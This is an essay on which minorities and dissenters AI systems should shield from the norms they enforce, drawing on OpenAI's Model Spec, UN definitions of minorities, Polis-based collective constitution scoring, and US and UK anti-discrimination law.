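# Which minorities and dissenters should be protected from norms that AI systems enforce?

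## What does it mean to be protected from a norm that an AI enforces?

AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it) now answer questions, mark schoolwork, screen comments on websites and run errands online. In each of these jobs they enforce norms, meaning standards of conduct, speech or belief that they apply by refusing, filtering, correcting, ranking, framing or acting. A chatbot that will not write a racist joke applies a norm against racism. One that answers a question about vaccines with the position of medical bodies applies a norm about which authorities to trust. A user who shares the norm will hardly notice it, while someone who differs from the majority may run into it daily. Whether that person has a claim to protection depends partly on what the norm does to them, and therefore on how the system enforces it.

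### How an AI system enforces a norm

Many of the clearest examples come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the behaviour policy (a developer's written statement of how its model should behave) for the models behind ChatGPT. The October 2025 version pairs sample requests with answers that the company approves or rejects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 revision for teenage users and an August 2026 revision that, among other changes, clarifies how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

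Refusal is the most familiar way an AI enforces a norm. If a user asks for a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the assistant should decline. Few refusals are total, though. In the same example, the assistant offers to write a persuasive letter that targets nobody in particular. In September 2025, OpenAI adopted a style it calls safe completion, in which the model helps as far as it safely can. The user still gets a text, but it has been changed to fit someone else's norm.

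Classification works differently, because the person the system judges is often not its user. In one of OpenAI's samples, a business asks the model whether a blog comment is spam and tells it to answer only yes or no. The site can then delete the comment. The commenter never wrote to the model and may never learn that one was involved. If the business asked whether the comment was hateful or misinformation instead, the model's answer could determine who gets to speak on the site.

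When an AI adds a correction or warning, the user still gets what they asked for. An assistant asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, for example, should write the argument and note that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI also sees a limit to such additions, holding that a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without a lecture on ethics first. Corrections can change what people believe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites work by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

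Framing, the choice of which views to present and at what length, is harder to see. On contested questions, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. An encyclopaedia would do much the same, but it means that a view with few adherents tends to get few lines, however good its arguments. Framing also influences what people think. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing alongside an opinionated language model shifted users' views on policy issues.

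Finally, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with other software, can enforce a norm by what it does or declines to do. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland. It says the assistant should hold off on the search and suggest rest and a talk with a professional. That seems humane, but an agent taking the same approach could obstruct someone whose religious vigil it mistook for mania. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant must not become an enforcer of law or morality on its own initiative, so it should not report users to the police. But the company monitors for misuse and, after human review, may refer cases of imminent and serious danger to the authorities.

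Agents are already consumer products. *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet Sostav, cites Bloomberg on the wider release of Dots, an OpenAI agent that can look things up, prepare documents and track prices by itself. According to OpenAI's *Release notes*, a user can give it a payment card for purchases. A norm limiting what the agent will buy, or from whom, would work rather like a shopkeeper's refusal to serve.

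### Where the norms come from

AI systems learn some norms from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Tomašev and colleagues call arguably the most common approach to alignment, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The raters' sense of what is polite or reasonable influences their judgements, and so influences the model.

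Behaviour policies are more deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, which the company divides into hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can lift, and defaults, which they can. Where local law requires a deployed model to leave something out, OpenAI wants each answer to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A business that deploys the model may instruct it to speak as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know that anyone has changed the default.

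The behaviour a user meets in practice may match none of these. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can produce unintended behaviour. A minority may therefore face a norm that no one wrote down or would defend.

### Who asks for protection

Identity groups, whose members share a trait such as race, sex, disability or sexual orientation, are the familiar claimants to protection. When a law or policy forbids certain treatment based on that trait, the trait is a protected characteristic, and, among the people who share it, those the rule covers are a protected group.

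Members of a religious or value minority share commitments about how to live, such as a faith, a diet or a way of settling disputes. They usually have difficulty with norms written on the assumption that everyone lives as the majority does. People disagree about whether "minority" should refer to numbers, power or vulnerability.

Political dissenters reject a prevailing political view, or the government that holds it. AI systems often enforce norms against them by withholding information. OpenAI gives the example of a question about Tiananmen Square. It rejects both a plain refusal and a pleasant paragraph about the square's place in Chinese history that omits the 1989 massacre.

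People who make heterodox claims, meaning factual claims that contradict the consensus of the relevant experts, differ from people who dissent over tax policy because their claims can be factually wrong. An assistant that pretended they couldn't be would mislead everyone else who asked. People with abhorrent views defend what most people find morally repugnant. OpenAI does not want its assistant to be neutral on some of these views. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

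A person or group can fit several of these descriptions. A creationist congregation is a religious minority that makes a heterodox claim, and it may also teach things about women or gay people that outsiders find abhorrent. Since no single category can determine what protection such a congregation deserves, it makes more sense to ask what it wants protection from.

### Four things that protection can mean

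Protecting people from attacks made with an AI means restricting what other users can do with it. For example, if a pupil asks for more taunts to use against a gay classmate, the assistant should refuse under OpenAI's rule on hateful content. The classmate isn't part of the conversation and will probably never know about it.

Protection from unequal service covers people who use the system and people whose work someone submits to it. The same request should get the same quality of response, whoever is involved. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem for marking twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria. If Mike's proof gets five out of five, giving Maria's 4.5 is a violation. This protection is the easiest to audit, because a tester can swap the names and compare the results without first deciding who is right.

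Protection from misrepresentation concerns what the system tells other people about a group. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant describes a traditional council of elders, explains why communities value it, and adds that some of its rulings have been criticized for departing from national law or human rights standards. In the rejected answer, the assistant says modern courts should probably replace it. Fair description evidently leaves room for criticism, so a group that wants all criticism left out is asking for more than protection from misrepresentation.

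An exemption is permission for a person or group not to follow a norm that binds others. It differs from the freedom to change a default. Anyone may tell ChatGPT to argue one side instead of giving a balanced answer, so a dissenter can do this without anyone certifying that she belongs to a deserving group. An exemption would lift a hard rule for some people and keep it for the rest, so someone would have to decide who qualifies.

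A developer could give people still more choice by letting each assistant follow its own user's values. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled a population with such assistants. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, and at every step the user's values move towards that estimate by the gap between them multiplied by a constant, the "alignment strength". Because the estimate partly reflects the past, a strong and unchanging pull can hold people to values they would otherwise have revised, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. This result comes from equations and simulations, and real users may behave differently. Still, it is a reason to doubt that personal tailoring would be enough protection, since people may need room to dissent from their own earlier views as well as from their neighbours'.

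An invented but ordinary case shows how the four protections differ. A religious community of a few hundred families runs a school and asks a chatbot to help write a chapter on the origins of the world for ten-year-olds. If a hostile neighbour asks the same chatbot for a leaflet that calls these families vermin, the chatbot should refuse, as it should for any other group. The chapter should be as well written as one for a large church. If a state school wants a page about the community, the page should describe its beliefs in terms its members would recognise.

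Exemption is a more difficult form of protection. Suppose the community wants the chapter to teach that God made the world six thousand years ago. If the chapter presents this as what "our community believes", the chatbot only has to drop its usual balance, which any user may ask it to do. But if the chapter says that geologists have confirmed the date, the claim is false, and the children who will read it never agreed to do without accuracy. ChatGPT might well comply, because OpenAI treats even honesty as a default that explicit instructions can override, but the community has a poor case that it must. And if the community wanted the chapter to call the children of another faith unclean, it would be seeking exemption from the same norm that protects it against the neighbour's leaflet.

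### Covering everyone, or only the weaker side

Each of these protections also needs a scope. Symmetric protection covers everyone with respect to a trait, so a rule about race protects white and Black people alike, while asymmetric protection covers only the disadvantaged side. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user in Brooklyn wants a roommate advertisement that says "no white people". The assistant should write the advertisement without those words, which treats the rule about race as symmetric. When another user wants to exclude parents, the assistant should include that, because the policy does not treat parenthood as a protected trait.

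A symmetric rule can be applied without ranking groups, and people on every side can see that it covers them. However, the same insult can do very different damage depending on whether the target's group runs the local courts and newspapers or fears them. An asymmetric rule tries to account for that difference, but it requires someone to decide which side is weaker, and the answer varies by country. Christians, for example, are a large majority in Brazil and a small minority in Pakistan. A national law can settle the question for one country, but a chatbot that follows the same rule in every country will misjudge the balance of power in some of them.

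### Why scale changes the problem

ChatGPT is the obvious example of such a chatbot. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1 billion in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In December, Sostav reports, the company said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, twice the number it had given in February. These are OpenAI's own figures, but even if the true numbers are much lower, one change of wording in its policy can reach Baptists in Texas, where there are many, and in Turkey, where there are few, at about the same time. OpenAI recognises the danger and tells the assistant not to dodge a subject where the same evasion, "repeated at scale", could drive some opinions out of public debate.

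A slanted newspaper has rivals, and its readers generally know about the slant, but an AI system's norms are often less visible. Businesses may keep their instructions to the model confidential, in which case the assistant should neither confirm nor deny what they contain. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions of its own to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover the many products that other companies build on its models.

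Appeal is weaker still. A user who thinks the assistant has misapplied a rule cannot successfully argue the point, because OpenAI instructs it not to let users talk it into a different reading of the policy. There is a good reason for this, since people seeking bomb recipes would also argue. OpenAI does collect public comments and has changed the Spec in response, which may help later users but gives no remedy to the person who complained. The consultation has also been small. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, roughly one for every 1.2 million of today's weekly users, and acknowledged that the studies were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet".

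*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that this pattern is general. As a system becomes more versatile and spreads to more varied people, conflicts of value and imbalances of power grow, and so does the gap between what its makers know and what the people it affects can find out. The paper's example is predictive policing, software that forecasts crime from past arrests, where the communities that bear the consequences are least able to correct the model. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements to support it. It fits chatbot refusals less well than some other forms of enforcement, because a refused user can rephrase the request, change a default or try a competitor. Those options aren't open to a commenter whose post a classifier has deleted, or to a community that an assistant misdescribes to strangers.

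## Is a minority defined by numbers, by power or by vulnerability?

A developer that wanted to give such a community extra protection would first have to decide whether it is a minority, and counting its members would not help much. Billionaires are few, but hardly anyone thinks they need protection from a chatbot's norms. Black South Africans under apartheid made up most of their country's population, yet a much smaller group imposed rules on them. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers have defined minorities in several ways, nearly always with governments in mind.

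### Two United Nations definitions

Much of the legal argument concerns Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. The article protects the right of members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their own culture, practise their own religion and use their own language. The treaty does not define "minority".

In a 1977 study for the UN, the Italian jurist Francesco Capotorti defined a minority as "a group numerically inferior to the rest of the population of a ..." and "in a non-dominant position". Its members must be nationals of that state, differ from everyone else in ethnicity, religion or language, and show at least an implicit wish to preserve what makes them different. *Are Indigenous Peoples Minorities?*, an article from the European Centre for Minority Issues, calls this the most frequently cited definition. Non-dominance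 means a lack of control over the political, economic or cultural institutions that set the norms. Capotorti's definition therefore excludes both a small ruling class and an oppressed majority.

Fernand de Varennes, who became the UN's independent expert on minority issues in 2017, kept the requirements of smaller numbers and a shared culture, religion or language, but dropped those of non-dominance, nationality and the wish to preserve an identity. His working definition, from *Effective promotion of the Declaration on the Rights of Persons* (2019), covers any group with a shared culture, religion or language that makes up less than half the population of a whole state. In the English text of *Education, language and the human rights of minorities* (2020), a person can belong to a minority "without any requirement of citizenship, residence, official recognition or any other status".

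De Varennes bases this mainly on the wording of the treaty. A definition that a UN sub-commission proposed in 1951 covered only non-dominant groups that were loyal to the state and large enough to preserve their traditions. None of those conditions appears in Article 27. International law gives the words of a treaty their ordinary meaning unless the parties intended a special one, and the ordinary meaning of "minority" is just the smaller part. His report to the United Nations also relies on the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. In 1994 the committee stated that migrant workers and even visitors can belong to a minority, and that a government cannot decide by itself whether one exists. It did not require a minority to be non-dominant.

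He also has a practical reason, which is that governments can use extra conditions to avoid recognising minorities. Officials can decide that people are not "traditional" minorities, not citizens or not sufficiently "dominated". When de Varennes asked for submissions for a follow-up study, *Effective promotion of the Declaration on the Rights of Persons* (2020), some governments replied that they had no minorities because their constitutions guaranteed equality. A few others said that any vulnerable group could be a minority.

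De Varennes points out that the UN's Commission on Human Rights rejected Capotorti's definition, and he wants UN bodies to stop using it. But usage varies. *Who are minorities?*, a training page from the UN System Staff College, describes minorities as "typically non-dominant".

If a minority did not have to be non-dominant, Afrikaans speakers would have counted as a linguistic minority even while their party ran South Africa. That is tolerable as long as the status brings only the rights in Article 27, because a powerful group does little harm by speaking its own language at home. It would be harder to defend if the status also brought asymmetric protection, such as a chatbot rule against mocking the group, because rulers would then have a protection that their subjects lacked.

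### Unequal treatment as the test

The Canadian judge Jules Deschênes ran into the limits of Article 27 while drafting a definition of "minority" for the UN. In *Proposal concerning a definition of the term "minority"*, Deschênes (1985) recounts that a reader in Somerset complained that his draft left out "blacks in South Africa, women in the United Kingdom and gays". He replied that women and gay people are hardly ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities. De Varennes largely agrees. He notes that people with an unusual sexual orientation or political ideology can be a minority in the everyday sense, as can blue-eyed people in a brown-eyed country, but Article 27 does not cover them. De Varennes's successor, Levrat (2024), is more open in *Promoting diversity on minority issues to strengthen the universal dimension*, observing that minority issues also exist for sexual orientation, social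 origin and other status.

Black South Africans were a numerical majority ruled by a smaller group. A UN memorandum of 1949 had accepted that a majority can be "in the position of a minority" when a smaller group dominates the state and imposes its own language and culture. Deschênes rejected the idea. By his estimate, at most a quarter of UN members respected democratic liberties, so it would have classed most of humanity as minorities. He also thought it insulting. He wrote that an oppressed majority needed liberation rather than protection, because it has a right to govern itself and the freedom to practise its culture, language and religion would be far too little.

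In *The Problem of Minority Groups* (1945), the University of Chicago sociologist Louis Wirth defined a minority as a group whom others single out for unequal treatment because of their physical or cultural characteristics, and who therefore regard themselves as objects of collective discrimination. A minority in this sense can be any size. Wirth observed that Black residents were the overwhelming majority in parts of the American South but were still unmistakably a minority, because they were subordinate socially, politically and economically. His definition also implies a dominant group with higher status and greater privileges.

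Wirth's approach suits an AI developer better. Deschênes worried that the label could bring a claim to self-determination, which a developer has no power to grant. A developer writing an asymmetric rule against racist abuse has no reason to exclude Black South Africans just because they are a majority.

But Wirth's definition is hard to apply. Unlike a head count, it requires judgements about how a society treats people and how they see themselves. People who have grown used to a low position may not feel discriminated against, and so would not count as a minority. The treatment of some groups is also disputed. Many conservative Christians in rich countries believe that universities and companies single them out, while many of their compatriots think Christians are still privileged. A developer who used Wirth's definition would have to take a side in such disputes.

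### Vulnerability and lost votes

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin bases the duty to protect people on their vulnerability rather than their group status. He treats vulnerability as a relation, in which a person is vulnerable to somebody with respect to some interest. Whoever has the power to affect that interest has a special responsibility to protect it, and the responsibility grows with the power. The operator of a website that uses a classifier to delete comments therefore has a responsibility to the commenter, whether or not she is a dissenter or belongs to a minority. A lonely widower from the majority faith who talks to a chatbot every night may have a stronger claim on its maker than a confident member of a small religion who uses it for spreadsheets.

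Legislators tend to use the idea of vulnerability more narrowly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The legal theorist Martha Fineman thinks picking out vulnerable groups is a mistake. She argues in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that everyone is always vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on institutions that can fail too. People differ in their resilience, meaning the resources they get from families, schools, employers and the law. Calling some people a "vulnerable population" stigmatises them and lets everyone else imagine they are self-sufficient. She would rather examine how institutions distribute resilience. An AI company might apply this by giving every user clear explanations and a working appeal, without drawing up a list of deserving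 groups.

That would help people who are left off every list. It helps less when people's interests conflict. If one user wants a joke and another person would be its target, both are vulnerable in Fineman's sense, and the company has to find out who has more resilience. In practice it would probably look at things like wealth, health and exposure to violence, and would soon be comparing groups again.

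In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher of democracy Thomas Christiano describes a persistent minority as a group that always or almost always loses when people vote. Its members need not share ancestry or faith. The majority may try to treat them well by the majority's own standards, but the two groups never agree on what good treatment is, so the minority lives in a world that other people have arranged to suit themselves. Christiano thinks this weakens the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority comes from giving everyone an equal say.

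A definition based on repeated defeat fits political and moral dissenters better than the UN definitions do, and it also fits the human ratings that developers use in training. If three raters in a hundred always prefer a different answer, training will usually push the model away from that answer, even if no one means those three any harm. But people who want to bring back slavery also lose every vote, so repeated defeat can only be part of a claim to protection. The claim also depends on whether the losers wanted to run their own lives or other people's.

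### The same cases under each definition

The table applies these tests to seven cases. Fineman has no column because her answer would be yes in every row.

| Case | Small and non-dominant | Under half of a state's people, with a shared culture, religion or language | Suffers unequal treatment | Vulnerable to others' choices | Keeps losing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black South Africans under apartheid | No, a majority | No, if taken as one group | Yes | Yes, to the state and employers | No, they had no real vote to lose |
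| Women | No | No | Yes, in many countries | Depends on income, law and family | Rarely, since their votes divide |
| A wealthy ethnic minority | Unclear if it is rich but has no political power | Yes | Often | Yes, to mobs and hostile governments | Yes, if parties follow ethnic lines |
| Hindus in India | No | No | Not as a national group | Varies from person to person | No |
| Hindus in Britain | Yes, if British nationals | Yes | Sometimes | Somewhat, to employers and officials | Seldom, since their votes divide |
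| Billionaires | No | No, wealth is not a culture | No | Less than most people | Perhaps on taxes, but money buys other influence |
| A sect of 300 people | Yes, if nationals who want to keep their faith | Yes | Depends on the neighbours | Yes, to almost any official | Yes, wherever its wishes differ from the majority's |

Several of these answers depend on how the group is described. Zulu speakers, for instance, made up well under half of South Africa's population, so de Varennes's definition would have protected their language under apartheid. It would not have protected them from the laws restricting where they could live, because those laws applied to them as part of the Black majority.

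Wealthy minorities are the hardest case for anyone who equates power with money. Deschênes mentions the Indian merchants of Burma and East Africa and the Chinese of colonial South-East Asia, groups that owed their position largely to colonial rule. Many of them gained economic strength through trade but did not control the state. When Idi Amin ordered Uganda's Asians out in 1972, their wealth did not protect them. A chatbot that treated a prosperous group as dominant, and therefore as an acceptable target, could help prepare the way for another expulsion.

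The sect is a difficult case because it has only 300 members. Deschênes set no minimum size for a minority, but he thought a state need not spend public money on a group out of all proportion to the benefit. Respecting the sect costs less for a chatbot than for a state, which might have to build it a school. But the chatbot may describe the sect inaccurately, because so small a group leaves few texts for training, and the model may fill the gap with details from a larger, more prominent cult.

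### Which population should a worldwide model count?

Hindus take up two rows because they are about four fifths of India's population and under 2% of Britain's. De Varennes counts within a whole state, so he can classify them differently in each country. Counting this way also matters within a single country, as it did when English-speaking business owners in Quebec challenged a provincial law that required them to advertise in French. In 1993 the Human Rights Committee decided that Article 27 concerns minorities within a state, so members of Canada's English-speaking majority could not invoke it, even in Quebec, where French speakers outnumber them. The business owners still won, because the committee found that the law violated their freedom of expression, a right that majorities also have.

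A model used in most of the world has no single state whose population its developer can use to define minorities. If the developer counted the whole world, every religious group would be a minority, since even Christians, the largest, make up less than a third of humanity. That wouldn't help the developer decide whom to protect. The developer could count the model's users instead, but then a group that left because it found the product hostile would make up a smaller share of the count.

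The user's own country is a more natural choice, and a service can often guess it. That works for a Hindu in Leicester who wants help with a complaint about her employer. But she might instead ask for an essay on Hindu nationalism in India, to publish in a British magazine. Hindus are the majority in India and Muslims are a minority. In Britain both are minorities, and some of the magazine's readers may take the essay as a reason to dislike their Hindu neighbours.

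Many protections don't depend on which group is smaller. Maria's proof deserves the same mark as Mike's in every country, and a symmetric rule against calling people vermin works equally well in Leicester and Lucknow. Asymmetric rules do depend on the reference population, and it seems most sensible to count the people among whom the harm would happen, such as the residents of the town where a leaflet will circulate. A chatbot often won't know where that is, but it can ask the user or fall back on a symmetric rule.

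Whether someone is in a minority can also be judged against the people who made the norm. A Baptist in rural Alabama may belong to the local majority and yet hold views that are rare among the employees and raters who influenced the model. He has no control over the AI company, so he is non-dominant towards it however large his group is. Nearly every other user is in the same position, including the people who disagree with him, so it gives him a good argument for a say in the rules but a weaker one for a special rule of his own.

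### Minorities that an algorithm finds

A 2023 experiment gave members of the public such a say and used software to identify the minorities among them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. They wanted to use principles from the public in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns from its own judgements of how well answers fit a written list of principles. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth ran the public consultation, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

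The organisers chose about 1,000 Americans to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so each person judged only a small share of the statements. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team then selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and used these to train a model. In tests, this model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on principles from Anthropic, and matched it in language and mathematics. It was still unclear, according to *C3AI*, how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

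Polis groups people who vote alike, without using their race or religion. It records each person's votes as a row of numbers, reduces the rows to points on a two-dimensional map, and groups points that lie close together. In this case there were two groups. The method can therefore find a minority that has no name and appears on no legal list.

The groups matter because of a measure called group-aware consensus, which Polis uses to find statements with support on every side. For each group, one takes the number of agreements plus one and divides it by the number of votes plus two. Then one multiplies the results:

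score = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) for the first group × the same fraction for every other group

Adding one to the votes in favour and two to the total votes keeps tiny samples from producing extreme results. A group whose only vote is in favour gets two thirds rather than 100%, and a group with no votes gets one half.

Suppose that 90% of a group of 700 and 20% of a group of 300 agree with a statement. Overall agreement is 69%, but the score is only 631/702 × 61/302, or about 0.18. The smaller group has in effect blocked the statement, and it could have done so with far fewer members, because the formula gives each group the same weight whatever its size.

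Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, doubts that such exercises protect minorities. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), he compares AI models to judges. Both have to apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee, and when several answers fit the rules, both must draw on some set of values, which raises the question of whose. He regards the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. That is too harsh a description of the formula, since a majority of 69% can lose. But while a minority can block a principle, it cannot get one adopted without enough support from the larger group. If 95% of the smaller group want the AI to respect a practice of theirs and only 30% of the larger group agree, the score is about 0.28 and the principle fails. Values that matter to only one group therefore stay out of the constitution, and the model treats the practice according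 to whatever habits it picked up elsewhere.

The measure also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. Suppose 30 people in the larger group object to a statement, while its other 670 members and 90% of the smaller group agree. The score is 671/702 × 271/302, or about 0.86, so the statement looks like common ground. If Polis had put the 30 in a group of their own, the score would have been about 0.03. They might be the only participants whom the principle would hurt, but if they vote like the rest of the larger group on most other statements, the software is unlikely to separate them. The sect of 300 would probably not get to vote at all, because a random sample of 1,000 Americans has only about a one in a thousand chance of including a member.

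## Which groups does the law protect, and do its lists suit AI?

When legislators forbid discrimination, they usually list traits, such as race and religion, rather than studying how people vote or asking how many people share each trait. A developer could use such a list to avoid much of the argument over who counts as a minority. But the lists differ a good deal, and legislators wrote them with employers, landlords and governments in mind.

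### Closed lists and open ones

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a closed list of nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. A man whose boss sacks him for supporting a particular football club has no claim under the Act, however unfair the sacking. Judges can't add to the list, but they decide what its words mean. They have accepted some philosophical beliefs under "religion or belief" and ruled on the meaning of "sex".

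The United States has several closed lists for different fields. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title II of the same Act, which covers places like hotels and restaurants, leaves out sex. The Fair Housing Act includes disability and "familial status", which mainly means having children under 18 at home. None of these lists includes political opinion, although Washington, D.C.'s own law protects political affiliation.

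Human rights treaties tend to have open lists of protected grounds. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both name sex, race, religion and political opinion, among others, and then add "other status". Judges at the European Court of Human Rights have used those words to cover disability and sexual orientation, which the Convention's drafters did not name in 1950.

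Article 14 applies only where the facts touch on another Convention right, such as the right to private life, whereas Article 26 applies to any law. In 1987 the Human Rights Committee relied on Article 26 in the case of Mrs Broeks, a Dutch woman who had lost her unemployment benefit because married women, unlike married men, had to prove that they were breadwinners. The committee found that the Netherlands had discriminated against her, although the Covenant contains no right to unemployment benefit.

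An open list helps people whose trait nobody thought of in advance, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a difference in treatment has an objective and reasonable justification, and it requires much weightier reasons for differences based on some traits, such as race and sex. The court may take years to decide a case, while an AI assistant would have to decide in seconds whether being a night-shift worker is an "other status", and it might decide differently in the next conversation. A closed list is cruder, but an outsider can check whether the developer sticks to it.

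### Both sides of a trait, or one

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services. She claimed that the department had passed her over for promotion in favour of a lesbian woman, then demoted her and given her old job to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against her. They required her, as a member of a majority group, to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority.

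In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms. The Court did not decide whether the department had discriminated against her. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the requirement forced judges to sort people into majorities and minorities, and he thought they had no sound way to do this.

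Disability law is different. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a worker without a disability can't sue because an employer favoured a disabled colleague. One practical reason is that treating disabled people fairly often means treating them differently, for example by giving a dyslexic candidate more time in an exam. If people without disabilities could sue too, every other candidate could challenge the extra time.

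| Trait | Whom US federal employment law protects | Whom Britain's Equality Act protects |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Everyone | Everyone |
| Sex | Everyone | Everyone, but men can't object to special treatment for pregnancy or childbirth |
| Sexual orientation | Everyone, since judges treat it as part of sex | Everyone |
| Religion | Everyone, including people with none | Everyone, including people with none |
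| Disability | In the main, disabled people | In the main, disabled people |
| Age | People aged 40 or over, against treatment that favours the young | Everyone |
| Marriage | Nobody, as it is not on the list | Married people and civil partners, but not single people |
| Political opinion | Nobody, as it is not on the list | Nobody by name, though some philosophical beliefs qualify |

An AI developer could reasonably copy this mixture of one-sided and symmetric rules. A one-sided rule is easy to defend when a chatbot writes longer image descriptions for blind users, since this does sighted users no harm. A symmetric rule makes more sense for grading, because marking Maria's proof more generously than Mike's would harm Mike. It is harder to choose a rule for insults, because employment law deals with them mainly when they come from bosses and colleagues, and has few rules about what a stranger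 may write.

### How American courts admit a new group

American discrimination law comes from the Constitution as well as from statutes. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires every state to give people the equal protection of its laws. Nearly all laws treat some people differently from others, so judges examine most of these differences only lightly. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out three levels of review. Under rational basis review, a law survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. A law that classifies people by sex faces intermediate scrutiny and must be substantially related to an important objective. A law that classifies people by race faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws that classify people by disability or income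 get only rational basis review, so statutes protect disabled Americans much more strongly than the Constitution does.

The idea that courts should look more closely at laws affecting some groups comes from a 1938 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Carolene Products*. The Court deferred to Congress and upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat across state lines. But in footnote 4 it suggested that judges might have to look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities". Unlike a dairy company, which can find allies after losing a vote and win the next one, a despised minority may keep losing because prejudice leaves it without allies.

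Judges later turned the footnote into four factors. They ask whether the group has historically suffered discrimination, whether its defining trait affects people's ability to contribute to society, whether it has obvious, immutable or distinguishing characteristics that make it a discrete group, and whether it lacks political power. If a group passes, judges call it a "suspect class" because they suspect the motives behind laws that single it out. They often call groups that get only intermediate scrutiny "quasi-suspect".

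Ten constitutional scholars, Bagenstos, Bhagwat, Corbin and colleagues (2025), argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors of Constitutional Law in Support of Respondents* that no single factor is necessary or sufficient for a classification to get closer review. Laws that classify by sex get it even though women are not politically powerless, while laws that classify by age do not, even though children are. The scholars also explain how a test about disadvantage leads to a symmetric rule. Judges decide whether a trait is suspect by looking at the people who suffer most from its use, such as Black people in the case of race. Once judges have decided that race is suspect, a white person can invoke the same strict scrutiny.

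In *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argued, contrary to the footnote, that being discrete and insular often helps a group politically. People who live near each other, worship together and can't easily hide what they are can organise fairly easily and put pressure on members who would rather let others do the work. Ackerman worried more about groups that are anonymous or diffuse. A gay man in 1985 could protect himself by keeping his orientation secret, but a movement needed people willing to come out, and each of them suffered for it. Poor people are hard to organise because they are scattered and often hope to stop being poor.

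Ackerman's argument applies to AI to some extent. A company that consults the public will hear from churches and campaign groups with offices and staff. It is much less likely to hear from people who have left a strict sect and don't want their families to find them. But his argument is about political bargaining, and a well-organised group can still suffer terribly, as Jews in 1930s Germany did despite having many organisations.

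### Transgender people under the test

Tennessee bans doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them live as the other sex, but allows the same drugs for conditions such as early puberty. The Supreme Court upheld this law 6–3 in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). The majority reasoned that the law classifies patients by age and medical use, so they didn't have to decide whether transgender people are a suspect class. The Harvard Law Review comment *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny* says the Court gave little guidance on that question.

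Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a concurrence that Thomas joined, argued that transgender people fail the test. Her reasons are that nobody can ascertain at birth that a child is transgender, that some people later "detransition" and identify with their original sex again, and that the word covers too many identities to describe a discrete group. She also reads the test strictly, noting that judges have refused to treat mentally disabled people, the elderly or the poor as suspect classes and that, as far as she can tell, the Court has never admitted a new class under these factors.

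Bagenstos and colleagues reply that footnote 4 itself names religious minorities, although nobody can tell a person's religion at birth and converts get the same protection as everyone else. They also find the birth requirement circular. Being transgender means having an identity that conflicts with the sex recorded at birth, so a test of what others could see at birth excludes transgender people by definition.

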